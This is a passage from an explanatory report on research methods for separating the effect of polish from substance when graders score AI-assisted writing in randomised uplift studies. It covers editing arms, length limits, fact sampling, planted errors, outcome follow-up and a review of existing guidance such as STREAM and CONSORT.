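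Asking graders to guess the source takes a few seconds per text, but small studies give imprecise estimates. With 100 guesses per group, split evenly between right and wrong, the interval around an index of 0 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, which is as wide as the range in the stricter rule of thumb. A high index is also ambiguous, because graders who believe AI writes better may guess the source from the quality.

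The larger limitation is that the index measures only whether graders suspect AI help. Graders who cannot tell which texts had AI help can still reward fluent ones, so ratings can be heavily biased towards polish even when the index is perfect.

### Editing the control group's drafts

Si and colleagues' rewriting made polish similar across their proposals, but it couldn't show how much difference polish would have made. A third arm can measure that:

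1. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI.
2. An editor takes a copy of each unaided draft, corrects the grammar, smooths the wording and tidies the layout, without adding, removing or changing any claim.
3. Someone who doesn't know what the researchers expect compares each pair of drafts and reverses any change of content.
4. Graders score a shuffled pile of original drafts, edited drafts and AI-assisted texts. No grader sees both versions of the same draft.

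Suppose the average scores on a 10-point scale are 5.0 for the unaided drafts, 5.7 for the same drafts after editing, and 6.2 for the texts written with AI. The measured gain from AI access is 1.2 points. Editing alone added 0.7 points, which leaves 0.5 for substance.

That division depends on what graders do when they suspect AI. In the table, AI access raises suspicion by 0.5, and the two lower rows include an assumed penalty of 1 point.

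| Assumption | Substance | Polish | Suspicion | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for suspected AI | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Penalty, and a person edited the drafts | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Penalty, and a chatbot edited the drafts | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

If a person edits the drafts, they still look human, and graders penalize only the AI group's texts. The true gain in substance is then 1.0, but subtracting 5.7 from 6.2 gives only 0.5. If a chatbot edits the drafts and they look as suspicious as the AI group's texts, graders penalize both sets equally and the penalty cancels out. The subtraction then gives the right answer, although this design understates how much graders like polish. Editing with the same AI tool that the participants use is therefore better, provided that somebody checks its changes closely.

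The subtraction also assumes that editing adds as much polish as AI access does. If editing added only half as much and there were no penalty, polish would have added 1.4 points and substance would have fallen by 0.2. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting the AI group's texts through the same edit. If those texts then averaged 6.3, comparing them with the edited texts written without AI would give a gain in substance of 0.6.

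Two other assumptions are harder to test. The first is that editing changes only polish. An editor who makes a vague argument clear may also have improved its substance, in which case the estimated effect of polish is too large. The second is that polish adds the same number of points to a weak draft as to a strong one. The calculation also can't show how much of the 0.7 points is grader error and how much is deserved because polish is part of quality.

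Editing is cheap, but separating polish from substance requires many more texts. If scores have an SD of 1.5 points, about 25 texts per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the full gain of 1.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 0.5 points of that gain due to substance takes about 140 per group. Most published experiments on AI-assisted writing were large enough to detect a gain in ratings, but a study of the same size could easily be too small to show how much of the gain came from polish and how much from substance.

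### Equal lengths and plain text

A simpler approach is to prevent some differences in polish. Researchers set a narrow length range, say 450 to 500 words, and participants type into a box that accepts only plain text. Every grader then sees the same font and spacing, with no headings or bold type. Even a request for about 500 words, like Contractor and Reyes's, may be enough to keep lengths similar.

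Setting a length limit takes almost no effort, and it avoids the mistake of adjusting for length after AI has changed it. The limit has to apply while people are writing, because cutting long texts afterwards would remove more content from one group than from the other.

Limiting length or formatting also changes what a study measures. If AI helps mainly by letting people cover more ground, an experiment with 500-word answers will miss that benefit, and its result won't apply to reports with no length limit. Requiring plain text doesn't work when the task is to make a slide deck or a PDF guide for a golf club. These limits also don't remove fluency or a confident tone, and a chatbot may be better than a hurried person at fitting an argument into 500 words.

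### Checking facts apart from the prose

Checking every fact was too expensive for Noy and Zhang, but researchers can check a sample. An assistant lists the factual claims in each text and restates each one in a plain sentence. Checkers then look up a random selection of these claims without seeing the original text or knowing who wrote it, so the text's style can't influence them.

With 450 texts, ten claims per text and five minutes per claim, checking every claim would take 375 hours. Checking three random claims per text would take about 113 hours and still allow a comparison between the groups, though not a reliable judgment of any one writer.

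Researchers have to decide beforehand whether to count errors per text or per claim. A long memo with four errors among 40 claims has a lower error rate than a short one with two among 10, but it contains twice as many mistakes that a reader could act on. AI tends to lengthen texts, so the two measures could favour different groups.

This method detects invented statistics and references, but not bad reasoning or omissions like the one in Surge AI's tax case. For example, a BCG consultant could report every figure in the spreadsheet correctly and still recommend the wrong brand.

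### Testing the graders with planted errors

Researchers can also test the graders directly. They put the same serious flaw into a plain and a polished version of several texts, then mix these into the work being graded. Each grader sees only one version of each text. Since the researchers know where every flaw is, they can count how many the graders catch, as Atlassian did with its draft proposal.

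Suppose graders take off 2 points when they notice a flaw, and they notice 60% of the flaws in plain texts but 40% in polished ones. Each flaw then lowers a plain text's score by 1.2 points on average and a polished text's by 0.8. If every text in both groups of an experiment contains one such flaw, polish adds 0.4 points to the measured gain because graders miss more of the flaws. It takes roughly 100 judgements of each version to tell 60% from 40% reliably.

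Planting known errors is especially useful in biological uplift studies, where nobody will carry out the plans. It can show whether experts miss more of these errors when the writing is good. A rubric with prerequisite steps also makes errors harder to overlook, and planted errors would show how much it helps.

Planted errors have to resemble the ones that occur naturally. A wrong sum is easy to plant and find, while AI's mistakes can be more plausible, like the dataset in one of Si's proposals that didn't exist. Graders who find one obvious planted error may also read more carefully than usual to look for others. Because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, a high detection rate doesn't prove that graders would notice unfamiliar ones.

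### Waiting for results

The most convincing test of advice is what happens to the people who receive it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues used this test in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Randomly chosen owners could ask a GPT-4-based business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked the owners' revenues and profits over five months instead of having anyone grade the advice.

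On average, the AI mentor made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% to 10% worse (the figures differ between versions of the paper). An exploratory analysis of the messages suggests that the owners of weaker businesses asked for help with harder problems.

A panel of graders could easily have missed this split, because a grader who sees only the reply can't tell who will read it. The same well-written reply may help an owner who knows which parts to ignore and hurt one who follows all of it.

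Business results are imperfect evidence because the owners reported their own revenues and profits, and an owner who liked the mentor might have remembered a better month. Revenue also depends on rent, weather, competitors and luck. With 640 people split evenly and no adjustment for earlier results, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, so this one could have missed a smaller average benefit. The estimates for each half of the sample are even less certain.

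Measuring later business outcomes does not fully remove the effect of polish. If confident wording persuades an owner to act on a bad suggestion, the loss will appear in the accounts. A study of whether AI helps businesses should count that loss because it is a real effect. A researcher who wants to know whether the advice itself was sound would still need a separate check.

The main drawback is that results like these take weeks or months to arrive. A compromise that takes less work is to grade everything and follow up only a random sample from both groups. If AI-assisted plans that scored 7 later succeed less often than unaided plans that scored 7, the graders were probably too generous to the AI group.

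### What current guidance covers

Three recent documents give an idea of how much of this researchers already expect of one another.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, names superficial fluency and verbosity as threats to validity, and two of its 33 guidelines cover grading. One calls for graders who don't know which texts had AI help and have no other role in the study, with identifying file details removed and the texts in random order. It also recommends calibration sessions and minimum levels of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. The other calls for using the same rubric in both groups and fixing it before data collection.

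None of the 33 guidelines covers checking whether graders could recognise the AI texts or how to hold polish constant. The agreement threshold wouldn't detect a shared preference for polish. A panel that scored texts by their formatting could meet it, while BCG's MBA graders, whose average agreement was 0.34, would not.

The same document recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. At that threshold, the hypothetical three-arm study would need about 240 texts per group instead of 140 to detect its gain in substance. The framework is voluntary. Its developers present it as a starting point for a standard and have not yet tested whether following it improves research.

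Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. They sorted the problems interviewees described into nine challenges, from recruiting suitable participants to models that change mid-study. Graders' preference for polish is not one of the nine. The paper discusses blinding mainly because participants know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect how they work. Interviewees mentioned blinding assessors as a partial remedy for that problem.

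This suggests that polish was not a prominent worry for the 16 practitioners running these experiments, though it doesn't mean they considered grader bias unimportant. The largest group of studies they discussed concerned biology, and some of the problems they raised, such as whether a task resembles the real world, come before any question about scoring.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard for reporting AI developers' tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria draw on advice from 23 outside experts. When people grade open-ended answers, a developer gets no credit for the criterion on grading unless it states whether the grading was blinded. Full credit also requires reporting the number of graders per answer and the method for settling disagreements. For a model grader, the developer must say whether anyone compared its scores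 with those of human experts or another model.

STREAM covers reporting, not test quality, so a developer can meet the blinding requirement by stating that the graders were not blinded. According to a footnote, some test designers found open-ended questions easier for models than questions with several correct options, because models can "compensate for limited knowledge with strong writing skills".

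| Document | Blinded graders | Check that blinding worked | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 guidelines for AI experiments | Advised | Missing | Named as a threat, without a specific remedy |
| Interviews by Paskov and colleagues | Mentioned as a partial remedy | Missing | Missing |
| STREAM | Not required, but developers must state whether graders were blinded | Missing | Mentioned in a footnote |

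STREAM's criteria were also written for tests of models, not for uplift studies. An appendix with preliminary advice on uplift studies covers tasks, participants, control groups and AI training, but not whether graders should be blinded. It refers researchers to medical standards such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for researchers to define their outcomes fully in advance and to report whether the people who assessed harms knew which treatment each patient had received. This advice is useful for uplift studies too, but it was written for trials whose outcome is usually a patient's health, not a piece of writing.
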